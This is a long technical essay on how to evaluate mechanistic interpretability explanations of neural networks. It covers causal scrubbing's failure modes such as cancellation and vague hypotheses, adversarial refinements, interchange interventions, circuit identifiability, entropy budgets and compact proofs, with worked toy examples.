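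One experiment tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the digits could be added, with 10,000 resamplings each. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of 0, as did the version that swapped the first two digits, since x₁ + x₂ = x₂ + x₁. For the other orders, the loss rose with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong. Shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2. The exact value is 66, which is twice the variance of the sum of four random digits, each with a variance of 8.25.

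A simplified version, worked out here by hand, shows why partly correct orders score better than completely wrong ones. Suppose the program swaps only the first running total, which is really x₁ + x₂, and leaves the later digits alone:

| What the first total supposedly represents | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 100% |
| x₁ + x₃ | 24.75 | 62.5% |
| x₃ + x₄ | 33 | 50% |

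If the hypothesis is that the total represents x₃ + x₄, the replacement can have any first two digits, and the loss is twice their combined variance, 2 × 16.5 = 33. If the hypothesis is that the total represents x₁ + x₃ instead, the second digit is still unrestricted and contributes 2 × 8.25 = 16.5. But matching x₁ + x₃ halves the variance of x₁ on average, so the first digit contributes only 8.25.

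All three features are sums of two random digits, so they sort the possible inputs into classes of the same sizes and permit the same number of swaps. The 24 hypotheses in the experiment also do this, because they have the same graph and differ only in the order of the digits. None is coarser than another in values or structure, so differences in their loss reflect only differences in accuracy. The original calculation is also always correct, so no swap can fix an error and offset the damage a false hypothesis does elsewhere.

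## How vague or false hypotheses can score well

Unlike the program that adds four digits, most networks make mistakes. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples in which a false hypothesis about such a network gets a perfect score, and Redwood Research's appendix gives more. The examples work in different ways, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix another.

### One node for a whole algorithm

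A hypothesis can pass because it specifies very little. Suppose part of a network sorts lists, and the hypothesis treats that part as one node whose feature is the sorted list. The program can swap activations between (3, 1, 4, 2) and (2, 4, 3, 1), but the node outputs (1, 2, 3, 4) on both, so nothing changes. The hypothesis passes whether the network uses mergesort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges them, or quicksort, which separates the smaller numbers from the larger ones and then sorts each group. The two algorithms are extensionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every input, so a test based only on the node's output can't distinguish them.

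*Practical Pitfalls* recommends reading "this part sorts a list" as "this part uses some algorithm that sorts a list", which is easy to forget when one algorithm seems obvious. The post tests a program that answers a yes-or-no question about two digits. A hypothesis that described a different calculation from the program's, but one that gives the same answers, had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels.

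A commenter replied that causal scrubbing can distinguish the two sorting algorithms if the researcher splits the sorting node in two. Suppose the network uses mergesort, with one component sorting the first half of the list and another sorting the second. A researcher who believes it uses quicksort matches the first component to "the numbers smaller than the first number" and the second to "the first number and everything larger". The smaller numbers are 1 and 2 on both (3, 1, 4, 2) and (3, 4, 1, 2), so when the network runs on the first list, the first component can take its activation, (3, 4), from the second list. If the second component keeps its own activation, (2, 4), the merged result is (2, 3, 4, 4), which is wrong. The limitation therefore comes from the hypothesis, and the researcher can fix it by making more detailed claims.

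Redwood Research lets a researcher rewrite the model's graph as a lookup table that lists the output for every input. Because the graph computes the loss, a model with zero loss on every input can even be rewritten as the constant 0. A hypothesis about the rewritten graph then scores 100% but contains no information about the network. Redwood says causal scrubbing checks whether an interpretation is faithful but doesn't guarantee that it is mechanistic. Readers therefore have to look at the graph as well as the score.

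### Cancellation

A hypothesis can also get the model's behavior wrong and still pass. This can happen through cancellation, where the swaps lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others, and these changes offset each other in the average.

The simplest example in *Practical Pitfalls* uses two-bit inputs. The correct label is the XOR of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The model just returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit, so the program swaps outputs between inputs with the same second bit:

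| Input | Label | Model's output | Intact loss | Average scrubbed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The swaps make the model worse on 00 and 10 and better on 01 and 11, by the same amount. In the earlier formula, the covariance is 0.25 for one class and −0.25 for the other. The post reports 100% loss recovered, which is correct under the formula used for the parenthesis classifier. But this model does no better than chance, so there is no performance to explain. Shuffling the labels also gives a loss of 0.5, so the score is 0/0 under the appendix's formula.

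The post's other example avoids this objection. Each input has three random digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the label is their sum. The model calculates the sum correctly but then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. When the program replaces that number with one from a random input, there are three possible results:

| Change to the last number | How often | Absolute error | Squared error |
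|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 | 16 |
| Average | | 2 | 6 |

The mean absolute error is 2 before and after scrubbing and 6.0 with random labels, so a false hypothesis recovers 100% under either formula. This is possible because the model always adds 2 by mistake. Without that mistake, the same swaps would raise the absolute error from 0 to 1.

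Squared error does reflect the harm, rising from 4 to 6. But shuffled labels would give 55.5, so the hypothesis still recovers about 96%. The last number accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the sum, so leaving it out of a hypothesis barely lowers a score based on variance.

*Practical Pitfalls* concludes that cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, because swaps then have more mistakes to correct. The post makes no claim about how often cancellation happens in trained networks.

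### Answers hidden in a feature

Redwood Research describes a game in which a false hypothesis makes the model look much better than it is. The player sees a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, the output of a scrambling calculation that is hard to predict without doing it. Half the rounds are in EASY mode and half are in HARD mode:

| Mode | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
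|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A model that can't calculate hashes should guess in EASY mode, where guessing earns 0.5 on average, and say "I don't know" in HARD mode, where guessing would lose 5. Its average reward is then 0.25.

The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its usual guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. Suppose the current input is a HARD number whose correct answer is 1. The program can replace it with any input for which the hypothesis also gives 1. Half of these are other HARD inputs, on which the model outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1. Swapping in that guess scores 10, because it matches the correct answer for the current input.

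| Mode | Intact reward | Scrubbed reward |
|---|---|---|
| EASY | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| HARD | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 2.625 |

The scrubbing program calculates the hashes when it works out the feature, then uses them to choose which guess the model gets. The model itself hasn't learned to calculate them. Scores on EASY rounds fall because half of the guesses become "I don't know", but HARD rounds count for much more.

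With the reward's sign reversed to make it a loss, the appendix's formula gives this hypothesis a score of about 273%, which would make anyone who saw it suspect a problem. But the same kind of error can go unnoticed in a larger model. If the hypothesis also left out another part of that model that contributed 2.375 points of reward, the two errors would cancel and the score would be 100%.

### Noise that averages out

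Splitting a node can also raise the score when independent noise averages out, as probably happened with the parenthesis classifier's head 2.1.

Return to the model that correctly outputs a number from 0 to 7, and suppose it gets its answer by averaging two components that each output the input. The hypothesis is that both represent only which half of the range the number is in. If the components share a replacement input, the scrubbed loss is 2.5, as before. Half of that comes from the spread of the labels within each half of the range, and the other half from the spread of the replacements. If the components take their activations from different inputs, averaging cuts the variance of the replacements from 1.25 to 0.625:

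| Replacement inputs | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both components | 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5 | 76.2% |
| Separate for each component | 1.25 + 0.625 = 1.875 | 82.1% |

The more specific hypothesis scores almost six points higher, although both versions are false in the same way. With many components instead of two, the score would approach 88.1%.

Redwood Research found the problem while working out how to test neurons that represent several features at once. In a simplified version, the features x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model should output x₁² + x₂², but it has only one neuron and outputs (x₁ + x₂)². The extra term, 2x₁x₂, is interference between the two features, and its average square is 4.

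Redwood treats this interference as unexplained error and takes it from a random input. The errors then fall on the wrong inputs, but the average loss is still 4, so the hypothesis correctly explains how well the model does. However, a researcher could write the interference as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂ and draw the two terms separately. The loss would then fall to 2, making the scrubbed model look better than the real one. As in the hash game, the hypothesis could then leave out something useful elsewhere without the score falling below 100%.

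### Components that push the other way

Some components lower a model's performance on the task being studied. In GPT-2-small's circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, name-mover heads raise the score of the correct name, while negative name-mover heads lower it.

Suppose the name movers add 5 to the logit difference and the negative name movers subtract 2, leaving 3. A hypothesis that omits the negative heads replaces their outputs with ones from sentences about other people. The logit difference then rises to about 5, or 167% of the original. If the hypothesis also omits a component that contributes 2 of that 5, the difference returns to 3 and the score to 100%, even though the hypothesis leaves out two components that affect every answer.

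In a discussion under the appendix, one of the developers of causal scrubbing described a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). A hypothesis that includes only one sin(x) gets every output exactly right but misses two of the three terms. Because the omitted terms cancel on each input, a researcher can't find them by comparing losses or outputs one input at a time.

### Comparing inputs one at a time

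*Practical Pitfalls* recommends looking at individual inputs to detect ordinary cancellation, and mentions that researchers at Redwood had begun doing this. One commenter suggested averaging the size of the change in loss on each input, which gives 0.5 in the XOR example and 1 in the "sum plus 2" example, instead of 0. In the hash game, looking at individual inputs would show that the reward on each HARD input rises by 5.

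*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) favors this kind of averaging when measuring how far a circuit is from the full model. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 2 on each of two inputs, and the circuit has 3 on one and 1 on the other. Averaging the relative errors on the two inputs gives 50%. Adding up the logit differences first gives 4 for both the model and the circuit, so the error is 0. The paper prefers the second method, partly because circuit discovery programs also average their scores across inputs. That method is a reasonable way to judge whether a program achieved what it was designed to do, but I don't think it is a good way to judge an explanation, since the circuit in this example is wrong on both inputs.

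Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst inputs instead. They took three published circuits and replaced the activations outside each one with activations from other inputs, using a million pairs of inputs per circuit. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. Besides the Mary-and-John circuit, they tested one that names the next parameter in a Python function's description and one that completes a range of years with a later year:

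| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the Mary-and-John circuit often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers speculate that components outside the circuit become active in those sentences. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement input, which had a parameter called "file". The year circuit was more robust, and its most likely answer matched the model's even on its ten worst pairs.

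These results came from combining any input with any replacement. The original tests of the Mary-and-John circuit changed only the names, so the object and place stayed the same. Gao and colleagues warn that tests on matched pairs of prompts will miss an important component if its activation varies between pairs but not within them. Even a test of every input could miss such a component if the replacements were too similar to the originals.

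### Comparing outputs

Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the model's own, as in the example of the reversed pairs, also prevents cancellation, because distances can't be negative and so can't offset one another. One reader of the appendix gave the example of a model that has learned sin(x) but is evaluated on data where every label is 0. If scrubbing under a hypothesis turns the output into cos(x), the average squared error over a full cycle stays the same, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Plotting the outputs would show the difference. The reply was that the researcher had chosen the wrong measure for explaining why the model predicts sin(x), and could use the distance from sin(x) instead. The reader pointed out that this requires knowing what the model computes. A researcher studying an unfamiliar network usually doesn't know that.

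Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored causal scrubbing, raised Redwood's noise-based objection to KL divergence in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls*. He extended it to heuristics that are active on some inputs but have no effect on average performance. A commenter replied that if a component computes a feature plus something else, the hypothesis that it computes only the feature is wrong and the score should reflect that, because otherwise researchers could dismiss gaps in an explanation as random fluctuations. They disagreed partly about whether such noise would matter on new data.

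I would report both average loss, which can show whether an explanation accounts for the model's performance, and distance from the original outputs, which can show whether it accounts for the model's behavior. Neither measure fixes the problem of noise that averages out. For the perfect 0-to-7 model, the labels and the original outputs are the same, so the more specific hypothesis still looks better.

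Evaluations based on outputs can also rank the wrong explanation higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size in pretrained language models. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then tested how well it reproduced the model's behavior on another 100, usually by checking whether it gave the same answers. When they resampled everything outside the circuits, the circuit with the better score reproduced the behavior less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four discovery programs had produced the circuits.

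The preprint's explanation is what it calls context distortion, meaning that the parts inside a circuit receive unusual inputs once everything outside it changes. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 wrong preferences the researchers had picked. This is decent evidence that distortion contributes, but it probably isn't the only cause, because KL divergence and the share of matching answers can give conflicting results. A small shift in probability can change the answer when two options are nearly tied, and a large shift may leave it unchanged when they aren't. The check on new prompts also used resampling, so it doesn't directly show which circuit the intact model uses.

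### An adversary who adds detail

Redwood Research doubts that any efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. Its causal scrubbing appendix proposes a weaker check, based largely on ideas from the Alignment Research Center. One person proposes a hypothesis, and an adversary tries to add details that change its score. If a detail changes the score considerably in either direction, the original hypothesis left out something important.

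Redwood combines the two sets of claims by taking the join of the hypotheses, which permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. In the hash game, the adversary can add the game mode. HARD inputs can then be swapped only with other HARD inputs, on which the model says "I don't know", and EASY inputs only with EASY inputs that have the same guess. The average reward falls from 2.625 to 0.25, the same as the intact model's. In the 0-to-7 example, the adversary can require both components to use the same replacement input, and the loss goes back up from 1.875 to 2.5.

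A join permits fewer swaps than the original hypothesis, but it can still produce a higher loss. In the XOR example, the adversary can forbid swaps between 01 and 11, which lower the loss, and keep those between 00 and 10, which raise it. The losses on the four inputs are then 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75, exposing the hypothesis as false.

A few months after *Practical Pitfalls* was published, one of the method's authors asked in the comments why causal scrubbing uses the fullest set of swaps. If a hypothesis is true, none of the swaps it permits should affect the output, so a researcher could instead test it with the set that harms the output most. The author suggested that this is equivalent to letting an adversary choose a second hypothesis and scrubbing the join of the two.

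One co-author expected an adversarial test of this kind to catch the post's main examples. The join catches XOR but not "sum plus 2". In that example, the absolute error always equals 2 plus the replacement for the last number minus the original. Whatever detail the adversary adds, scrubbing still draws 1 and −1 equally often, so the differences average to zero and the mean error stays at 2.

Another commenter described a harsher test that does work here. The program gives every input in a class the same replacement, chosen to raise the error as much as possible, instead of drawing at random from the class. If it always uses 1 as the last number, the error stays at 2 for half the inputs and rises to 4 for the rest, so the average becomes 3. No join can do this, because a join always draws at random from whatever classes remain.

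The worst set of swaps is more useful for finding gaps in an explanation than for comparing explanations. The same post author noted that a maximum probably gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. Explanations of real networks are approximate, and one unusual input could give a nearly correct hypothesis the same bad score as a useless one. The fullest set of swaps gives a more stable average but lets errors cancel. A researcher can run both, since they test the same claim.

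Redwood's proposal also had an unsolved problem when the appendix came out. The adversary may need to rewrite the model's graph to state the missing detail, and the rewritten graph may not fit the original hypothesis. For example, a model that adds three numbers could be written as (a + b) + c or as a + (b + c). One graph has a node for a + b and the other has one for b + c, so there is no direct way to match their nodes and combine the features. With larger graphs, there may be no way to combine them at all. Redwood calls this "a pretty bad problem" because rewriting seems very important in practice, and says that ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

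### When several explanations pass

Several explanations may pass even a stricter test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability. They borrowed identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network is small enough to check every circuit, so they ran each one by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

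They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that might implement them. They tested each candidate with interchange interventions, which also check swaps that should change the output. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total after excluding redundant ones. So this stricter test also didn't show which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

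The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These numbers don't apply directly to causal scrubbing, because Méloux and colleagues removed everything outside a circuit, whereas causal scrubbing would have resampled it. Resampling might have ruled out some of the 85 circuits. They acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

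Having several explanations isn't always a problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that describing it at another level of abstraction gives another. For example, "it sorts the list" and "it uses mergesort" can both be true. But the explanations Méloux and colleagues counted conflict, because they involve different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons.

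Allowing more complicated matches between algorithm and network makes conflicts easier to find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that any suitable algorithm can be mapped onto a network if the mapping is allowed to be complex enough. Many people feel that a network doesn't really implement an algorithm that needs such a mapping. The paper leans towards accepting these mappings anyway, because they would in principle let someone control the network. Causal scrubbing could allow similar complexity even though it matches nodes one to one, because the model's graph can be rewritten.

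Evidence from language models is more mixed, and most of it comes from preprints that haven't been peer reviewed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the number of surviving explanations may depend on the testing method.

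*ScrubID* (Uyar, 2026) measured how much equally simple circuits for the same task differ in GPT-2-small, on a scale from 0 for identical circuits to 1 for circuits with nothing in common. The largest difference in each run averaged about 0.36 for the Mary-and-John task and 0.59 for induction. I give these figures little weight because they come from one independent researcher and the Mary-and-John circuits contained on average 124 of the model's 156 components, which hardly narrows down the mechanism. Despite the paper's name, its published results use activation patching with matched prompts and don't include causal scrubbing.

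*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found less redundancy. After identifying circuits that track whether something is alive, the researchers removed each circuit's connections and ran the same discovery program on what remained. In all four models, the best replacement could barely do the task. This is good evidence against a compact backup circuit with entirely separate connections. There could still be rival circuits that share some connections with the original, since removing the original would break those too. The researchers also acknowledge that a backup could be spread over many more connections.

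Whether researchers need a unique explanation depends on how they plan to use it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several might be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behavior or helps someone control it. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation never narrowed the options to one. Any of the 85 circuits could be used to predict the answers to XOR, but a researcher who wants to know what will happen when a particular neuron is changed would have to choose among them, and can't do that from a perfect score alone.

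## Ways to weigh coarseness against accuracy

A hypothesis that claims almost nothing can get a perfect score, so a score needs a second number that measures how much the hypothesis claims. Researchers have proposed measuring how freely the swaps can vary the inputs, how many inputs an explanation covers, how long a proof is, or how many connections a circuit has.

### An entropy budget

In its appendix, Redwood Research considers how to encourage specific explanations, but says it hasn't thought about this much. It tentatively suggests a budget for the total amount by which a hypothesis can reduce entropy. Entropy is highest when every copy of the input is an independent draw from the dataset, and each restriction on swaps lowers it.

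The appendix gives no example, but the model that outputs a number from 0 to 7 can supply one. Each run uses two copies of the input, one for the label and one for the output, so independent draws would have 6 bits of entropy. Here is the scrubbed loss of each feature against the bits of resampling it permits (the vertical spacing is not to scale):

```
Scrubbed loss
 10.5 |              * distance                  * none
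 10.0 |                            * even or odd
  7.0 |                                  * is it 0?
  2.5 |                            * half
  0.5 |              * pair
  0.0 |* exact number
      +-------------------------------------------
       3             4             5             6
                    Bits of resampling
```

Good hypotheses are low and far to the right on the plot. The half beats the even-or-odd feature, since both permit 5 bits and the half has a quarter of the loss. It also beats distance from 3.5 on both counts. But the plot doesn't show whether the half or the pair is better, because the half permits one more bit but has 2 more points of loss. We can choose between them by stipulating a budget for how many bits a hypothesis may remove from the maximum of 6. The half is the best choice if the budget is 1 bit, and the pair is best if it is 2.

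Measuring the reduction instead of the total prevents one kind of padding. In the "exceeds 3" example, splitting the irrelevant component C into two nodes adds 2.58 bits of resampling without testing anything new. The split also raises the maximum by 2.58 bits, so the hypothesis still removes about half a bit.

The budget can mislead when two hypotheses use different trees of inputs. Suppose two hypotheses both say that the same two components represent the half. One treats the components as separate nodes and permits 7 bits out of 9, a reduction of 2. The other combines them into one node and permits 5 bits out of 6, a reduction of only 1, even though it permits fewer swaps. On the same three-copy tree as the first, the combined version still permits 5 bits, because both components always receive the same number, and its reduction is 4.

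This matters for black boxes, such as the hypothesis that the parenthesis classifier's output depends on whether the string is balanced. That hypothesis scored 100% regardless of how the classifier worked. On its own tree, which has two copies of the input, it removes 0.83 bits of entropy. On a tree with 51 copies, the number of strings in a run of the complete explanation, it would have to use the same string in every copy that feeds the classifier. If there are 100,000 equally likely strings, that removes over 800 bits. An entropy budget can therefore penalise a black box, but only if someone first chooses a detailed tree for all the hypotheses to share.

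### Swaps between nearly equal inputs

Causal scrubbing requires swapped inputs to have exactly equal feature values, yet researchers accept hypotheses that lose some performance. Redwood Research calls this an inconsistency in its approach. It proposes generalized causal scrubbing, in which a hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, so that similar inputs can be swapped more often than dissimilar ones.

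Equivalence classes can't express "close enough". If 0 is equivalent to 1, 1 to 2, and so on up to 7, then 0 is equivalent to 7 and the whole dataset is one class. Assigning probabilities to the swaps avoids this. For example, each number from 0 to 7 could keep its own activation half of the time and take each neighbour's a quarter of the time. Since 0 and 7 have only one neighbour, they would keep their own three quarters of the time, so that every number still comes up equally often.

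| Rule | Bits of resampling | Scrubbed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, as classes | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Neighbours, with unequal probabilities | 4.33 | 0.44 |

The neighbour rule permits more resampling and has a lower loss. Grouping values into pairs allows 2 to be swapped with 3 but not 3 with 4, although the model has no boundary between 3 and 4. For a continuous feature, the neighbour rule is the more accurate description.

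The probabilities also make the space of hypotheses continuous, so a program can improve a hypothesis by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. This makes the second number more important, because a program that minimised only the loss would raise each input's chance of keeping its own activation to 100%, and the hypothesis would then permit no replacements.

Redwood had worked with this version only "a bit" and listed unsolved conceptual problems. For instance, there are several ways to define the union of two hypotheses, and it isn't obvious which is the most principled. Small differences that are harmless at one node can also add up over several, since two neighbour swaps in a row can turn 0 into 2.

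### Predicting how the output changes

Interchange interventions give a hypothesis more ways to fail because it must predict new outputs. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a component's activation with its activation on a second input, and makes the matching replacement in the explaining graph. The network and the graph should then give the same output.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that one location holds the sum of the first two digits. If the network runs on (1, 2, 3) with that location's activation taken from (4, 5, 6), it should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because 1 + 2 and 4 + 5 are different. It might take the activation from (3, 0, 6) instead, and the output should stay at 6.

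The extra swaps in interchange interventions can expose a false hypothesis that passes causal scrubbing. Suppose the hypothesis says a component carries the exact input number, from 0 to 7, but the network ignores that component and uses another path. Under causal scrubbing, each activation is replaced with itself, so the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention might run the network on 2 with the component's activation from 7. The hypothesis predicts an output of 7, but the network outputs 2. Across all 64 swaps, the prediction matches the output only in the 8 self-swaps, an accuracy of 12.5%.

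The theory behind these interventions, set out in full in *Causal Abstraction*, also rules out some features that are too fine. The researcher translates activations into feature values by running the network on each input and pairing the activation with the value the hypothesis gives. If a component outputs 1 whenever a number exceeds 3, the exact-value hypothesis fails, because an activation of 1 would have to mean both 5 and 8. A test that compares only final outputs can miss this failure, because a 1 produced by 5 has the same effect as a 1 produced by 8.

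Most explanations of real networks do not match the network exactly on every intervention, so *Causal Abstraction* defines a graded measure of agreement. It requires three choices: how to measure the similarity between the explanation's result and the network's, what probability to assign each intervention, and how to summarise the similarities in one number. One set of choices gives interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions for which the outputs match. Others give the average or largest distance between the results.

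These choices can change the verdict on a single experiment. Suppose the network outputs whatever number its one working component holds. The hypothesis is that this component represents only the half, and that another path supplies the position within the half, from 0 to 3. If the network runs on 2 with the component's activation from 7, the hypothesis predicts the upper half and position 2, which is 6, but the network outputs 7. Over all 64 pairs of inputs:

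| Summary of the same interventions | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs that match exactly | 25% |
| Average squared error | 2.5 |
| Largest squared error | 9 |

The average squared error equals the scrubbed loss for the half, which scored 76.2%. So most of the gap between 76.2% and 25% comes from the grading, though the interventions also differ.

*Causal Abstraction* bases the choice on how the explanation will be used. It suggests that, for safety reasons, some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful explanation, while for others faithfulness matters less. That is sensible, but the graded score doesn't measure how much of the network's computation an explanation specifies. For example, an explaining graph whose only internal value is the network's final answer matches every intervention on the output but doesn't explain the mechanism.

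### Averages and exact subsets

An average also doesn't show where a hypothesis fails. In earlier work, Geiger's group looked instead for the largest set of inputs on which the hypothesis holds exactly, meaning that every intervention between two inputs in the set gives the predicted output.

The two measures can rank hypotheses in opposite orders. Take the numbers 0 to 7 and two hypotheses. Under the first, every intervention between 7 and another number fails and all others succeed. Under the second, interventions fail only within the pairs 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7:

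| Failures | Average accuracy | Largest exact set |
|---|---|---|
| All involve the number 7 | 50/64 = 78.1% | 7 of 8 inputs |
| Spread over four pairs | 56/64 = 87.5% | 4 of 8 inputs |

The first hypothesis has a lower average but is completely right about seven inputs. The second can't include both members of any pair, so it must leave out half the inputs. For someone who wants to know when to rely on an explanation, the first result is more useful because it identifies the exception.

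In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) call the exact measure too rigid because a single failed intervention counts as total failure. They also find averages unsatisfying, since it is unclear whether an explanation that succeeds on 70% of interventions is mostly right or completely misleading. In their alternative, the researcher chooses a level of accuracy and measures how many inputs an explanation can cover at that level.

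### Different explanations for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2-small to add three numbers, each from 1 to 10, and searched its layers for partial sums. They could find each of the three numbers separately through layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers was partly accurate, as were the competing hypotheses. This suggests that the model doesn't finish one step on every input before starting the next.

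They therefore combined explanations, using different ones for different inputs. One set of inputs might follow "add the first two numbers first", and another "the third number is still separate". The remaining inputs get the trivial explanation, which contains only the total and is always accurate. The strength of a combined explanation is the share of inputs that don't get the trivial one. In the example where only 7 caused failures, giving 7 the trivial explanation could yield a strength of 87.5% with perfect accuracy.

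To divide up the inputs, a program tests every pair under each candidate explanation. For each candidate, it starts with the inputs that succeed most often and adds more while the average accuracy stays at or above the chosen threshold. It assigns the largest resulting set to the candidate that produced it, removes those inputs and repeats the process with the rest.

A second task, working out the truth value of short logical expressions, had only 64 possible inputs. At 100% accuracy, single explanations covered at most half the inputs, one combination covered 75%, and another covered 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every explanation covered all the inputs, so a researcher who reported only that result could not have used strength to choose among them.

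A combination of explanations always covers at least as many inputs as the best single candidate, because the program's first step picks the largest set that any one candidate can cover and later steps only add inputs. Only the size of the improvement is therefore informative. The search also checks only pairs of inputs within the same set. If 1,000 inputs were split evenly between two explanations, half of all the pairs would not count toward the threshold.

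Strength is also flawed as a measure of risk because it counts inputs but ignores how much information the explanation gives about them. "The first number is still separate" and "the first two numbers have been added" count equally for each input. The sets are also lists of inputs on which an explanation worked, so applying them to other inputs requires a rule, such as "when the first number is at most 3".

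### When the translation does the work

To run an interchange intervention on a network, researchers must find the part of an activation that holds a given value. Pîslar and colleagues searched only linear subspaces (sets of directions in activation space) of up to 256 dimensions. Most interpretability papers make a similar restriction, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it.

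The earlier theorem that any suitable algorithm fits a network if the mapping is complex enough comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). It holds because a complex enough mapping can itself do the calculation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

A small case shows how. Suppose a component just passes on a number from 0 to 7, and the hypothesis is that it stores whether the number is prime, plus the number's place in a list:

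| Place in list | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Not prime | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The translation looks up each number in this table. To run the network on 5 with the "prime" value from 6, it keeps the third place, changes "prime" to "not prime" and writes 4 into the component. The network then outputs 4, as the hypothesis predicts. All 64 interventions succeed, although no part of the network tests for primes. One could fill in the table for any feature true of exactly four numbers.

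Allowing only linear translations blocks many such tricks but can exclude genuine features. *Causal Abstraction* cites "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks as a case where linear methods don't recover what the network stores. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without this restriction, researchers have no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers can at least report what kind of translation they allowed and how large it was. Pîslar and colleagues did this and found stable results with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions.

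### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) measures an explanation by how much it shortens a proof of a model's accuracy. The paper studies small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. A program takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A good explanation gives a high guaranteed minimum from a short calculation.

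Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy without requiring an explanation of how it works. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, that would mean checking 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. A researcher who understands how the model compares numbers can write a proof of its accuracy that treats many inputs together. But if that understanding is slightly wrong, the proof has to allow for the worst error that could result, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

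Compact proofs handle vague hypotheses better than a scrubbed loss does. A lookup table of the model's outputs scores 100% under causal scrubbing, but as a proof it saves no work, because someone still has to check every entry. Errors that happen to cancel don't help a hypothesis either, because a valid guarantee can't rely on them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes explanations of networks good, therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together. It lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later work on the method.

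The weak point is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose an explanation has ten components, each off by 0.1 in no consistent direction, and the model's correct answer leads by 0.5. If the directions were random, the errors would overturn the answer about 5% of the time. But a proof has to allow for all ten errors pointing the wrong way, a total of 1.0, so it can't guarantee any of these answers even though the explanation is nearly right.

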